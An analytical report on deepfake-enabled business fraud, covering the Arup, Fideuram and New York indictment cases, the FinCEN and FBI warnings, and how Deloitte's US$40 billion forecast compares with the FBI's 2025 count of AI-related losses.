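# Deepfake-enabled fraud: the Arup case, the FinCEN and FBI warnings, and whether the losses are new

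## What happened at Arup, and has it happened again?

In deepfake-enabled fraud, criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) to pose as someone the victim knows or has reason to trust. A deepfake is a realistic but false video, image or audio recording of a person, made with AI. Voice cloning, the audio form of the technique, uses AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular person. When the target is a company, the crime usually counts as business email compromise (BEC). The FBI uses that category for frauds, with or without AI, in which criminals pose as an executive, supplier or lawyer to get a business to send money. CEO fraud is BEC in which the criminal poses as a senior executive of the victim's own company.

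The best-known deepfake-enabled fraud is the theft of HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, in January 2024. Most of the public account comes from remarks by a Hong Kong police officer that February and a few sentences from Arup that May. Larger cases have followed, including a theft from an Italian private bank and an alleged scheme against companies around the world that US prosecutors made public in November 2026. Neither seems to have involved a video meeting quite like Arup's, which was full of fake colleagues, but the rest of the method is very similar.

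### Arup, January 2024

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain. The supposed CFO wanted the employee to carry out a secret transaction, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The secrecy made the employee suspect fraud, but the criminals overcame that suspicion by pressing the employee to join a group video call, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems.

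On the call, the employee saw what looked like the CFO and other staff, at least some of whom the employee knew personally, and the doubts went away. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers averaging about HK$13 million (US$1.7 million) each, or HK$200 million in all. All 15 went through, to five bank accounts that Tech Monitor describes as local.

The fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office in Britain. According to Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, the company began investigating a week after the first contact. Police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press, and by then the full sum had gone. These dates fit only loosely, since a week from first contact in mid-January ends some days before the 29th.

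In February the police told reporters about the case without naming the company. They said officers in the city had never before seen a fake video conference in such a scheme. Arup identified itself as the victim on 17 May 2024.

Arup would not go into details while the police were investigating, but a spokesperson told Prakash that the criminals had used "fake voices and images", that the firm's finances and operations were unaffected, and that its internal systems were intact. The last point is the most informative, because it means that an employee with the power to make payments made them, and that this was not a hack in the usual sense. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, told Prakash in general terms that attempts to defraud companies, from phishing to voice cloning over WhatsApp, had risen sharply, and that he hoped Arup's experience would help raise awareness.

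The video call with the false CFO used pre-recorded footage, according to the police. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the videos involved no dialogue or interaction with the victim. He said the criminals had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and had used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. Tech Monitor quotes him as saying, "I believe the fraudster downloaded videos in advance".

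If Chan was right, nobody on the screen could have answered a question, so almost any question would have exposed the fraud. The number of people on the call helped the criminals. Chan said the employee made the transfers as instructed because the people in the conference looked like the real people. Tech Monitor calls this subtle peer pressure, which seems a fair description of a meeting where every senior person appears to think the payment is normal.

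Chan's qualifier, "I believe", matters, though. An early report, The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m in deepfake video call* (2024), presents his remarks about AI as speculation. Arup confirmed in May that the voices and images were fake, but did not say whether any part of the call was live.

The number of fakes is also unclear. Chan said that the conference had multiple participants and that all of them except the victim were impostors. Gangcuangco's *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million* reports the same claim from him in different words. But the police statement that Hong Kong Free Press carried in the same report refers to "someone posing as senior officers of the company", and coverage in May tended to mention only a fake CFO. None of these accounts gives a count. They also differ on the employee's gender, with The Guardian using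 "she" and the South China Morning Post "he". Anyone who cites the case for a precise claim about what deepfakes could do in early 2024 is relying on one officer's briefing.

Police had made no arrest when they spoke in February and were still investigating in May. Their account, as reported, follows the money as far as the five bank accounts. Other companies would benefit most from knowing whether anyone besides the employee had to approve payments of that size and, if so, what that person looked at, but the account does not cover this.

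### Fideuram, February 2026

Two years later, a much larger sum left Fideuram, a private bank owned by the Italian banking group Intesa Sanpaolo. This time the criminals targeted the bank's president, Paolo Molesini.

The newspaper Corriere della Sera made the story public on 25 September 2026, and *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* (Avico, 2026) summarises its report. In February Molesini received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa. The impostor asked for a series of urgent transfers through Fideuram's treasury so that Intesa would not lose a financial deal abroad. He claimed that Intesa could not make the transfers alone for practical reasons.

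For the confirmation, the criminals used AI to recreate the voice of a well-known business lawyer, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) mentions that they also used e-mails. On these accounts, the criminals impersonated the chief executive only in writing.

About €95 million was transferred. The money went mainly to China and Hong Kong, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026), and cooperation between banks in different countries brought part of it back. Avico writes that the bank recovered a good part of it, acting alone or with the Milan prosecutors. At least €36 million, which the criminals had turned into cryptocurrency, was still missing in September, so at most about €59 million, or a little over three-fifths, had been recovered. Headlines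 called it a €36 million fraud because of the missing money, but the figure people use for Arup is the amount the victim sent, which in this case was €95 million. Molesini later resigned, for personal reasons according to il Giornale.

These four reports appeared on the same day, and Avico's openly relies on the Corriere's, so they should not count as four independent confirmations. Avico also describes the criminals' second communication in the conditional, which Italian reporters use for claims they have not established themselves. The outline of the case looks solid, but who heard what, and when, is less certain.

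### The New York indictment, November 2026

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, whom they accuse of taking about US$129 million from companies around the world. The charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. Spanish authorities arrested Soall in June and Hazan in August, and UK authorities arrested Sheetrit in September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Extradition requests for all three are pending.

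The "super intelligence" in that title means ordinary AI. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026; the figure is in Australian dollars) attributes the wording to an order from President Trump. Prosecutors wrote "artificial intelligence" in the indictment itself, as the consultant Markus Brinsa notes in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (2026).

Everything that follows is allegation, and no court has ruled on it. According to the Associated Press report *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (ABC News, 2026), lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the AP's request for comment, and it was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer.

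Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, usually picking people in accounting who could approve a large wire transfer. An employee would get an e-mail in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential deal. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the e-mail sometimes came through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign, which made it look like routine legal paperwork. The group then called the employee by phone or video, using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive then referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm.

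The lawyer was also an impostor, using someone else's name. According to Brinsa's reading of the indictment, the group generally used the identities of real attorneys, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms, so an employee who searched for the name would probably have found a real person at a real firm. The fake lawyer eventually supplied the payment instructions. The money went to accounts in countries including the United States, Spain, Portugal, Greece, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China. The group then converted it into cryptocurrency and shared it out.

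Soall allegedly impersonated mainly British lawyers and worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", parts of which Brinsa quotes. The supposed lawyer tells the employee that the company being acquired is publicly listed, so confidentiality matters even more, and mentions insider trading for emphasis. If the employee asks whether any colleague has signed a nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer is to say that the chief executive expected the question and that the "answer is not yet", which leaves the employee with nobody to talk to.

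Prosecutors say Hazan's main role was to launder the proceeds. He allegedly boasted of laundering more than US$400 million in three years, over three times what this scheme is supposed to have taken. If the boast was true, most of that money came from other sources.

The known losses include US$11.6 million at a financial technology company in the United Kingdom, US$4.8 million at a hospital system in Missouri and about US$2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island, according to Information Age. Other victims include a hospital system in California, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts and a pet food company in Florida. If losses of a few million dollars were typical, a total of US$129 million would mean dozens of paying victims out of thousands of targets. By that rough estimate, the great majority of attempts failed, so looking only at the successful ones would overstate how well the technique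 works.

### Which checks failed, and which one worked

All three frauds began with a written message in the name of a senior executive, and such a message can be written without AI. The fraudsters then used a synthetic voice or face to make the message seem genuine.

The evidence that the fake made a difference is strongest at Arup, where the employee doubted the message and paid only after the call. In the Fideuram case, there is no comparable sign that Molesini hesitated before he heard the lawyer. In the New York case, it is unclear how much of the confirming AI did. Information Age and the Associated Press both write that the group used AI to impersonate attorneys as well as executives. But the Associated Press's step-by-step account mentions AI only for the chief executive's call, and Brinsa describes someone from the group simply playing the lawyer. An accountant who has never spoken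 to a particular London solicitor has no voice to compare with the one on the line, so a person with a script and the right accent works as well as a clone. A clone is more useful when the lawyer is well known, as in the Fideuram case, because the victim may know how he sounds.

In each case, an old and routine control failed. Before a company pays, someone should confirm the request through a channel that the requester did not supply. At Arup, the employee relied instead on a video call that the criminals had set up, and discovered the fraud only by asking head office after making 15 transfers. At Fideuram, calling Messina on a number the bank already had would presumably have exposed the fraud too. In all three cases, the criminals described a confidential or delicate deal, which discourages such checks by making an ordinary question to a colleague seem like a breach of trust.

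In 2024, fraudsters tried almost the same story on Ferrari. According to Fortune (2024), messages from an unfamiliar number, in the name of chief executive Benedetto Vigna, mentioned a big acquisition, a nondisclosure agreement on its way from a lawyer, and the need for discretion. A live phone call with a cloned voice followed. A live fake is more persuasive than a recording, but it also has to answer the victim's questions, and this attempt failed over a security question.

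Companies often rely on a second person to approve large payments. This works when criminals have deceived a clerk, but it is also less reliable when they have deceived someone senior, and Fideuram is the clearest example. Its treasury staff received a real instruction from their real president, so they had no fake voice to detect. The published accounts do not describe what approvals the treasury required, so how far its staff could have refused is unknown. A second approval would have helped only if someone in the treasury had the standing to hold up the president's order.

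The New York indictment describes one case in which a second check stopped the payment. On 8 October 2024 an employee at a major New York investment bank (Edelson calls it an investment firm) received an e-mail in the chief executive's name with a nondisclosure agreement attached and a lawyer to call. The employee was deceived and authorised a wire of about US$2.85 million. The bank's back office, which processes payments after someone else has approved them, then blocked it. A month later the bank in Rhode Island lost US$2.7 million to the same method.

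Brinsa, who has gone through the filing, reports that prosecutors give the back office's role half a sentence and do not explain why it stopped the wire. The staff may have distrusted the receiving account or the size of the payment, or they may have rung the chief executive. Whatever the reason, nobody there needed to recognise a deepfake, because the criminals had used it on a different employee. Brinsa recommends building on that separation. The employee should hang up and call the chief executive on a known number, and someone who was not on the call should confirm the receiving account using information that the callers did not provide. One stopped wire cannot show how often such a rule would succeed, but the rule has the advantage of not depending on how good the fakes become.

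## What did FinCEN and the FBI warn of, and on what evidence?

The criminals in all these cases needed bank accounts to receive the money. On 13 November 2024, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert mainly about criminals opening such accounts with AI-made identity documents. The alert covers fake executives like those in the Arup case in one sentence and a footnote. On 3 December, the FBI published a notice for the general public that covered a much wider range of frauds. Both agencies described how criminals use AI, but neither gave figures for how often they do so or how much they take.

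### How a false identity becomes a bank account

The scheme in the alert starts with an image of an identity document, such as a driver's licence or passport. According to FinCEN (2024), criminals either alter a picture of a real document or generate a new one with AI. They add stolen or made-up personal details, sometimes mixing real and false ones to invent a person, known as a synthetic identity.

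They then use it to apply for an account. A bank has to check who its new customers are, but when someone applies remotely, it can examine only an image of the document, sometimes with a live audio or video check as well. If the application succeeds, the criminals control an account that does not lead back to them.

FinCEN found that criminals had used such accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, including cheque fraud, loan fraud and unemployment benefit fraud. Some were funnel accounts, into which people pay cash in one part of the country so that others in the network can withdraw it elsewhere. This makes deepfake losses harder to add up. If someone steals a cheque and pays it into an account opened with a fake licence, the victim has lost the money to cheque fraud and AI has only helped the thief keep it, so it would be a mistake to count the same money again as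 a deepfake loss.

Live checks make the scheme harder, and the most telling red flags in the alert are signs that an applicant is trying to evade them. The applicant may complain of repeated technical glitches and ask to switch to another means of communication, or may use a third-party webcam plug-in, which can show the bank a previously generated video instead of live video. If the Hong Kong police were right about the Arup call, the criminals there also passed off recorded video as live.

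Honest customers have bad connections too, and FinCEN cautions that no single red flag is proof of wrongdoing. Some of the other red flags are quite specific to AI, such as an identity photo that matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. But the list also includes new accounts that make rapid transactions or send large sums to gambling sites and cryptocurrency exchanges, which a money launderer with a genuine passport might also do.

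Banks often discover the fakes only when they recheck the documents used to open an account. Sometimes they recheck only because they notice unusual activity. By then, criminals may already have moved money through the account.

### A rise without a number

A US financial institution that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. In the alert, FinCEN wrote that since 2023 it had seen "an increase" in reports describing the suspected use of deepfakes. It did not give a dollar amount or say how many reports it had received, so readers cannot tell from the alert how large the increase was.

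Others soon described the increase in stronger terms than FinCEN's alert supports. *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls it a "spike". *Deepfake Technology Emerges as Critical Threat to Financial Institutions* (Monet, 2025), written for accountants, calls it a "marked increase".

Some increase in deepfake reports would be unsurprising, because reports of all kinds were rising. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the total at 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, 4.6 million in 2023 and 4.7 million in 2024. That growth is too slow to explain a large jump in deepfake reports, but without a count nobody outside FinCEN can tell whether there was one. For comparison, banks and other depository institutions filed 1.5 million fraud-related reports in 2024, and just over a third of them concerned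 cheque fraud, according to American Banker's *Fraud and scams plateaued but got more expensive in 2024*. Much cheque fraud can be committed with stolen mail and a chemical that removes ink.

Each report records a bank's suspicion of both fraud and the use of AI. R Street Institute's *Protecting Americans from Fraudsters and Scammers in the Age of AI* points out that fear of penalties encourages banks to report too much. According to Thomson Reuters, a few large institutions file most of the reports, so one big bank that buys deepfake-detection software could shift the national trend. The reports can also undercount deepfake fraud, because a fake that the bank never detects produces no report.

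FinCEN asked banks to write the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any report connected with the alert, which made it possible to count them. *Dating or Defrauding* (2026), which FinCEN published in February, still referred banks to the alert for filing instructions. But by the middle of 2026 FinCEN did not appear to have published the number of reports filed under the term. Its review of fiscal 2025 lists the alert among the year's publications but gives no count. *Financial Trend Analyses*, FinCEN's list of its studies of trends in bank reports, included none on deepfakes as of June 2026. The closest study, on identity-related activity, covers 2021, before the reported rise began.

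The Treasury Department's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) gives no number either. It has a special section on AI, but for accounts opened with fake identities it repeats the alert's finding and cites the alert. FinCEN's director did not mention deepfakes when she told a House subcommittee about the bureau's work against fraud in July 2026 (Gacki, *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*, 2026).

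The lack of a published deepfake count may mean little, because FinCEN is slow to count other frauds too. It took almost two years to publish an analysis of the reports that followed its June 2022 advisory on the financial exploitation of older people, of which banks had filed more than 155,000 in a year. It issued an alert on cryptocurrency investment scams in September 2023 but did not publish a count until 2026, when it said it had analysed 33,904 reports. On that timetable, a deepfake count would not be due until 2027.

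When one comes, it will need careful reading. The alert told banks to look for deepfakes, so some of any later rise will come from banks looking for them. FinCEN's definition of deepfake media also includes AI-written text, which most people would not call a deepfake. The dollar figures in these studies are not losses. FinCEN described the US$12.7 billion in its cryptocurrency study as financial activity tied to suspected scams, but The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* described it as money "stolen from Americans".

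### Where the fake executives came from

FinCEN did have its own evidence about false identities. Its analysis of bank reports showed that criminals had opened accounts with documents that banks suspected were AI-made. This is good evidence that the method is in use and sometimes works, even if the banks were wrong about some of the documents.

FinCEN's statement about executives is weaker. The agency wrote that criminals had "reportedly" used AI to pose as an executive or other trusted employee and get victims to send large sums. Its footnote cites three government papers, a CNBC article on deepfake scams and CNN's story about the Arup case, but no bank reports.

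One of those government papers, from US security agencies including the FBI, dates from September 2023, before the Arup fraud, so FinCEN was not relying on Arup alone. But the alert adds no new case of a faked executive and no independent confirmation of what happened in Hong Kong. Citing it alongside Arup as further evidence that such frauds are spreading therefore largely counts the same case twice.

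### The FBI's four kinds of fake

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists 17 uses of AI, grouped by medium: five for text, seven for images, two for audio and three for video.

Criminals abroad can use AI to translate their messages into English without the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give them away. They can use AI-generated images in romance scams, sending victims private photos of a person who does not exist. They can use cloned audio to play a short clip of a relative supposedly in a crisis and ask for money immediately. They can also use AI-generated video to pose as a company executive, police officer or other authority figure in a live chat.

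Only the last of these resembles Arup, and it goes further than the recorded footage the Hong Kong police described. The FBI does not say which cases it had in mind or how common any of the 17 uses is. It lists fake pictures for manipulating markets alongside fake profile photos for romance scams, though one may be far more common than the other.

A public warning can reasonably describe methods without giving a national total. Someone who gets a call in a grandchild's voice needs to know that the trick exists, and a total would not help much. But the warning is poor evidence of scale. An agency's list of methods is fair evidence that criminals have used them or that investigators expect them to. It cannot show whether the methods are spreading, or whether a victim would have paid anyway after an ordinary phone call.

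The Treasury Department has since reported that more than 9,000 complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in the first seven months of 2025 involved AI. IC3 received 859,532 complaints of all kinds in 2024. If complaints continued at about that pace in 2025, a little under 2% of them involved AI. The true share is probably higher, since victims who never realise that AI was involved are unlikely to mention it.

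The US government has trouble counting scams, whether or not they involve AI. At least 13 federal agencies work on them without a common strategy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the agencies' data are too inconsistent for the government to accurately total the complaints it receives, according to Orrick's *GAO reports continuing lack of agency coordination to combat fraud* (2026). GAO had suggested that the agencies agree on a definition of a scam and produce a single estimate of how many consumers scams affect. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that they had done neither as of March 2026.

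### Looking for distorted hands

The FBI's December 2024 notice ends with seven pieces of advice. Five of them work however good the fake is. For example, families can agree on a secret word, and anyone who gets a suspicious call can hang up, look up the organisation's number and ring it. The other two depend on people noticing flaws in the fake, by looking for distorted hands, unrealistic teeth or eyes, wrong shadows and lag, and by listening closely to a caller's tone and choice of words.

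This fits poorly with the start of the same notice, where the FBI says it is publishing examples because AI-generated content can be hard to identify. In its annual report of April 2026, the FBI went further and called synthetic content "increasingly difficult to detect" (quoted in PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*). The advice has hardly changed, though. The ABA Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a leaflet that bankers produced with the FBI that September, advises checking whether the person on the screen blinks too much or too little.

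A July 2026 notice describes criminals who pose as the FBI. In one version of the scam, an AI-generated video shows a senior FBI leader urging fraud victims to file a complaint, and directs them to a counterfeit copy of the IC3 website.

The FBI repeats its list of visual flaws there almost word for word, then concedes that AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify" and that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. It advises readers who are still in doubt to contact security officials or the FBI, which is sensible as long as they do not use the contact details in the video.

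Neither notice gives a figure for how often people who look for these flaws find them. Measuring this would take a controlled test in which viewers judge real and fake clips without knowing which is which. AARP's *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026) has a pessimistic title, but it is a magazine feature, not a controlled test.

Even without a measured success rate, it is clear that the checklist can give false reassurance. A sixth finger is a good reason to end a call, but someone who looks for such flaws and finds none is likely to feel safer, even though their absence is no reason to trust the call. Some items, such as lag, also occur on genuine video calls, so people learn to ignore them. The Arup employee was suspicious at first but was reassured by the faces on the call.

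## Where does the US$40 billion figure come from, and how has it fared?

In May 2024, before either warning, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte published the best-known figure for losses. It predicted that generative AI could help raise yearly US fraud losses from US$12.3 billion in 2023 to US$40 billion by 2027. The firm opened its article with the Hong Kong video call and predicted more incidents like it.

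The US$40 billion figure is a forecast of nearly all the losses that victims of internet crime report to the FBI, whether or not AI was involved, though people often quote it as a forecast of AI fraud. It seems to come from the highest of three scenarios. The forecast has been quite accurate so far for total losses, but it is more than 20 times too high for AI fraud in 2025, judging by the FBI's first count of AI-related losses, which is very rough.

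### Scores for 26 kinds of crime

Deloitte started from the FBI's data. At the time, IC3 sorted complaints into 26 crime types, such as investment fraud, romance fraud and ransomware. Deloitte gave each type a "generative AI fraud risk" score and assumed a growth rate for it up to 2027 in three scenarios (conservative, base and aggressive), which differ in how far criminals adopt generative AI. It based the forecast on past trends and the views of its own fraud and risk specialists.

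The article describes this method in one short paragraph. It does not give the scores, the growth rates or the rule linking them, so outsiders cannot rerun the forecast with different assumptions. Readers also cannot tell how much of the growth Deloitte attributes to AI and how much it expected anyway. Deloitte seems to have separated the two, because the chart in the Korean edition, *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험*, shows a series for fraud excluding generative AI alongside the three scenarios, but neither edition's text gives a value for that series.

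Asking specialists was reasonable in early 2024, when the FBI had not yet counted AI-related losses. But the specialists gave informed guesses, and a growth rate of exactly 32% a year makes those guesses seem more precise than they are.

The article also doesn't specify which scenario produces US$40 billion. The conservative scenario gives about US$22 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud*, and the base scenario gives US$30 billion, according to Richardson (2024), *Scammers Using AI to Clone Voices, Drain Bank Accounts*. Richardson's article appeared on a cryptocurrency news site, which is not an ideal source for a Deloitte forecast, but its figure is consistent with the others. That leaves the aggressive scenario for the US$40 billion, which matches Deloitte's closing line that fraud could cost "as much as" that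 amount.

So the US$40 billion figure is probably the top of a range whose bottom is little more than half as high. In a later forecast, Deloitte gave its baseline scenario more prominence. That forecast uses complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission and covers authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick victims into sending the money themselves. Deloitte projected that losses would rise from US$8.3 billion in 2024 to US$14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year. The two forecasts measure different things, but the second is much less dramatic.

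The arithmetic behind the US$40 billion is also slightly off. Four years of 32% growth turn US$12.3 billion into about US$37 billion, and reaching US$40 billion takes about 34% a year. Perhaps Deloitte rounded up. *Trust under Pressure*, a set of slides by two of the firm's German cybersecurity specialists (Kaiser and Steinorth, 2026), gives the yearly figures as US$12, 16, 21, 28 and 40 billion. They grow by about 32% a year until 2026, then by 43% in the final year. The difference between US$40 billion and the total at 32% growth is almost US$3 billion, about what American businesses and individuals report losing to business email compromise in a year.

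Deloitte also sells fraud services to banks. Its 2024 brochure *Digital fraud* quotes the US$40 billion figure, promotes the firm's Digital Fraud Services, and lists the forecast's first author, Satish Lalchand, as one of three contacts. This commercial interest is a reason to want to see the scores. It does not make the forecast wrong, and people who advise banks on fraud are likely to know a lot about it.

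### What the US$12.3 billion was

The starting figure is the clearest evidence that the forecast covers more than AI. The 2023 losses for all 26 crime types in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* add up to US$12.347 billion, which rounds to Deloitte's US$12.3 billion. IC3's published total for 2023 was slightly higher, at US$12.5 billion. In an interview with Durrett (2025), in *Under attack*, Lalchand gave that total as US fraud losses in 2023 and applied the 32% growth rate to it.

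The 26 types include some crimes that are not really fraud, such as ransomware and threats of violence. They also include every investment scam and fake invoice that involved no technology more advanced than a telephone. Deloitte's Korean chart starts in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Deloitte's statement that AI "could enable fraud losses to reach" US$40 billion is easy to misread as a prediction that AI will cause US$40 billion of fraud. AI Magazine (2025) printed it as a prediction about "fraud enabled by gen AI". Quartz made a different mistake and called the US$40 billion US banking losses. AI CERTs, a training company, made the largest error by listing the US$12.3 billion as money lost to "Deepfake Fraud" in 2023, which would be nearly all the money that people reported losing to internet crime that year.

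Deloitte has made the same mistake. Its Korean edition describes the whole series, from US$12.3 billion to US$40 billion, as losses from fraud based on generative AI. Kaiser and Steinorth repeated the mistake in July 2026, with a slide that labels the series "GenAI-enabled fraud losses" and puts 2025 at US$21 billion. Victims reported US$20.9 billion in losses to IC3 in 2025 for all crimes combined. Three months before the slide appeared, the FBI had published its own count of AI-related losses, which was US$0.9 billion.

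### Two years of results

Deloitte's figure, if read as a forecast of total losses, can be checked against two years of data. The table compares IC3's totals with 32% annual growth and with a smooth path to the US$30 billion that Richardson gives for the base scenario. All figures are in billions of US dollars.

| Year | Growth at 32% a year | Smooth path to 30 | All losses reported to IC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
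| 2023 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| 2025 | 21.4 | 19.2 | 20.9 |
| 2026 | 28.3 | 24.0 | |
| 2027 | 37.3 | 30.0 | |

The forecast has done well so far, and few forecasts of crime are as accurate. The 32% path was about 2% too low for 2024 and less than 3% too high for 2025. Adding up the crime types, as Deloitte seems to have done for 2023, gives slightly lower actual losses of US$16.1 billion for 2024 and US$20.3 billion for 2025, which makes the 2025 figure about 5% too high.

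Losses grew by 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. To reach US$40 billion in 2027, they would have to grow by about 38% in both 2026 and 2027. If they keep growing at 26%, they will reach about US$33 billion, which is between the base and aggressive scenarios.

The forecast's accuracy so far doesn't show that Deloitte was right about AI, because reported losses were already growing faster than 32% a year before the forecast. They rose from US$4.2 billion in 2020 to US$12.5 billion in 2023, or about 44% a year. Extending that trend without considering generative AI would have given more than US$50 billion for 2027. Most of the rise also came before criminals had easy access to the new tools, since losses had reached US$10.3 billion in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year. Deloitte's aggressive scenario for AI was therefore a forecast of slower growth, and its accuracy is very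 little evidence of whether the risk scores were any good.

The growth since 2023 is still often attributed to AI. Durrett, paraphrasing an FBI spokesperson, calls AI "the culprit" in the surge since 2020. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson describes criminals moving to online services such as online banking and "incorporating AI tools to enhance their fraud", but doesn't say how much of the increase came from either.

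A better test is whether losses grew in the kinds of fraud where Deloitte expected AI to matter most. Deloitte gave business email compromise as an example of a fraud that may be especially vulnerable, because generative AI lets criminals target many victims at once with the same resources or fewer. It published a figure only for this kind, estimating that "generative AI email fraud" could cost about US$11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario.

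There is no sign so far that losses to business email compromise are climbing towards US$11.5 billion in 2027. They were US$2.95 billion in 2023, US$2.77 billion in 2024 and US$3.05 billion in 2025, so they would have to nearly double in 2026 and nearly double again in 2027. Even this comparison favours the forecast, because the totals include cases that didn't involve AI.

Total losses grew by US$8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025, and business email compromise accounted for only about US$0.1 billion of that. Investment fraud accounted for almost half, rising from US$4.6 billion to US$8.6 billion. Fake technical support had the next-largest increase, at US$1.2 billion. AI may have contributed to both increases, but the total cannot show whether it did.

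### The FBI's first AI count

The FBI's report for 2025, published in 2026, was the first to include a yearly figure for AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of US$893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and about 4% of the US$20.877 billion in total reported losses for the year.

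Investment fraud accounts for US$632 million of the US$893 million. Business email compromise is second, at US$30 million from 135 complaints. That sum is about 1% of all business email compromise losses, and US$11.5 billion would be 380 times as large. Scams in which a relative seems to be in distress, the usual example of voice cloning in public warnings, account for a little over US$5 million.

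The average AI-related complaint involves a loss of about US$40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes rather than from AI making frauds more lucrative. Investment fraud, which involves large losses with or without AI, makes up a much larger share of the AI-related complaints. Without investment fraud, the average loss is about US$14,500 for AI-related complaints, only slightly more than the US$13,100 for all other IC3 complaints.

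The count is less precise than it looks. The breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 complaints and US$799 million, so about 40% of the AI-related complaints have no crime type in the table. Even if the remaining US$95 million were all business email compromise, AI-related cases would still make up only about 4% of that category. The report also gives two figures for complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency. One table lists 7,623 complaints with losses of US$659 million, and another lists 8,712 with losses of US$742 million.

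The Treasury Department's figure of more than 9,000 AI-related complaints in the first seven months of 2025 works out at about 1,300 a month. Oddly, the rate must then have roughly doubled, to about 2,700 a month, for the total to reach 22,364 by the end of the year. There may have been a real surge in the autumn, victims may have started mentioning AI more often, or the FBI may have tagged complaints differently by the time it compiled the report. The FBI did not use the tag in its figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier year to compare.

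### Why the count is both too high and too low

An appendix to the FBI report defines an AI-related complaint as one where the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint can meet this definition without proof that the criminals used AI, and even if AI played no part in persuading the victim to pay.

This matters most for investment fraud. Suppose criminals set up a website for a nonexistent "AI trading bot" and a victim pays in US$100,000. The complaint will probably mention AI, and the whole US$100,000 would then count as AI-related, even if the criminals wrote the website themselves. The FBI does not report how many complaints are like this. But because investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, such complaints would not have to be very common to change the total noticeably.

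Undercounting could be a much larger error. Overcounting can inflate the figure by at most US$893 million, whereas the complaints without the tag contain almost US$20 billion of losses. Many victims have no way of knowing that AI was involved. A victim might discover that a voice was cloned by later speaking to the real person, but someone who spent three months exchanging messages with a fake investment adviser is unlikely ever to learn whether a chatbot wrote the replies. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI accepts the complaints and losses could be understated.

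The FBI takes this argument too far, though. Investment fraud cost more than US$8 billion in total, but only US$632 million of that had a reported link to AI, and the FBI writes that this demonstrates that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. The gap would be the same if the criminals in the other cases had used no AI. Victims probably do miss a lot of AI, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the computers of arrested scammers.

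Many victims also never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for this, and beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises its results. The group estimated that online scams and crimes cost US$148.2 billion in 2025, and that AI-enabled fraud cost US$6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, as is the group's estimate for cryptocurrency, so it appears to have used one multiplier for everything. If so, the US$6.3 billion is the FBI's AI figure scaled up, with the same faults, and adds no new evidence about AI. The summary is also wrong to say that AI-enabled fraud "added another" US$6.3 billion, because the FBI's total already includes AI-related losses.

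IC3's figures also undercount worldwide losses because foreign companies are more likely to go to their own police, as Arup did in Hong Kong. IC3 accepts complaints from abroad, and they accounted for almost US$1.6 billion of the 2025 losses, but it received only 918 from Italy and 4,106 from the United Kingdom that year.

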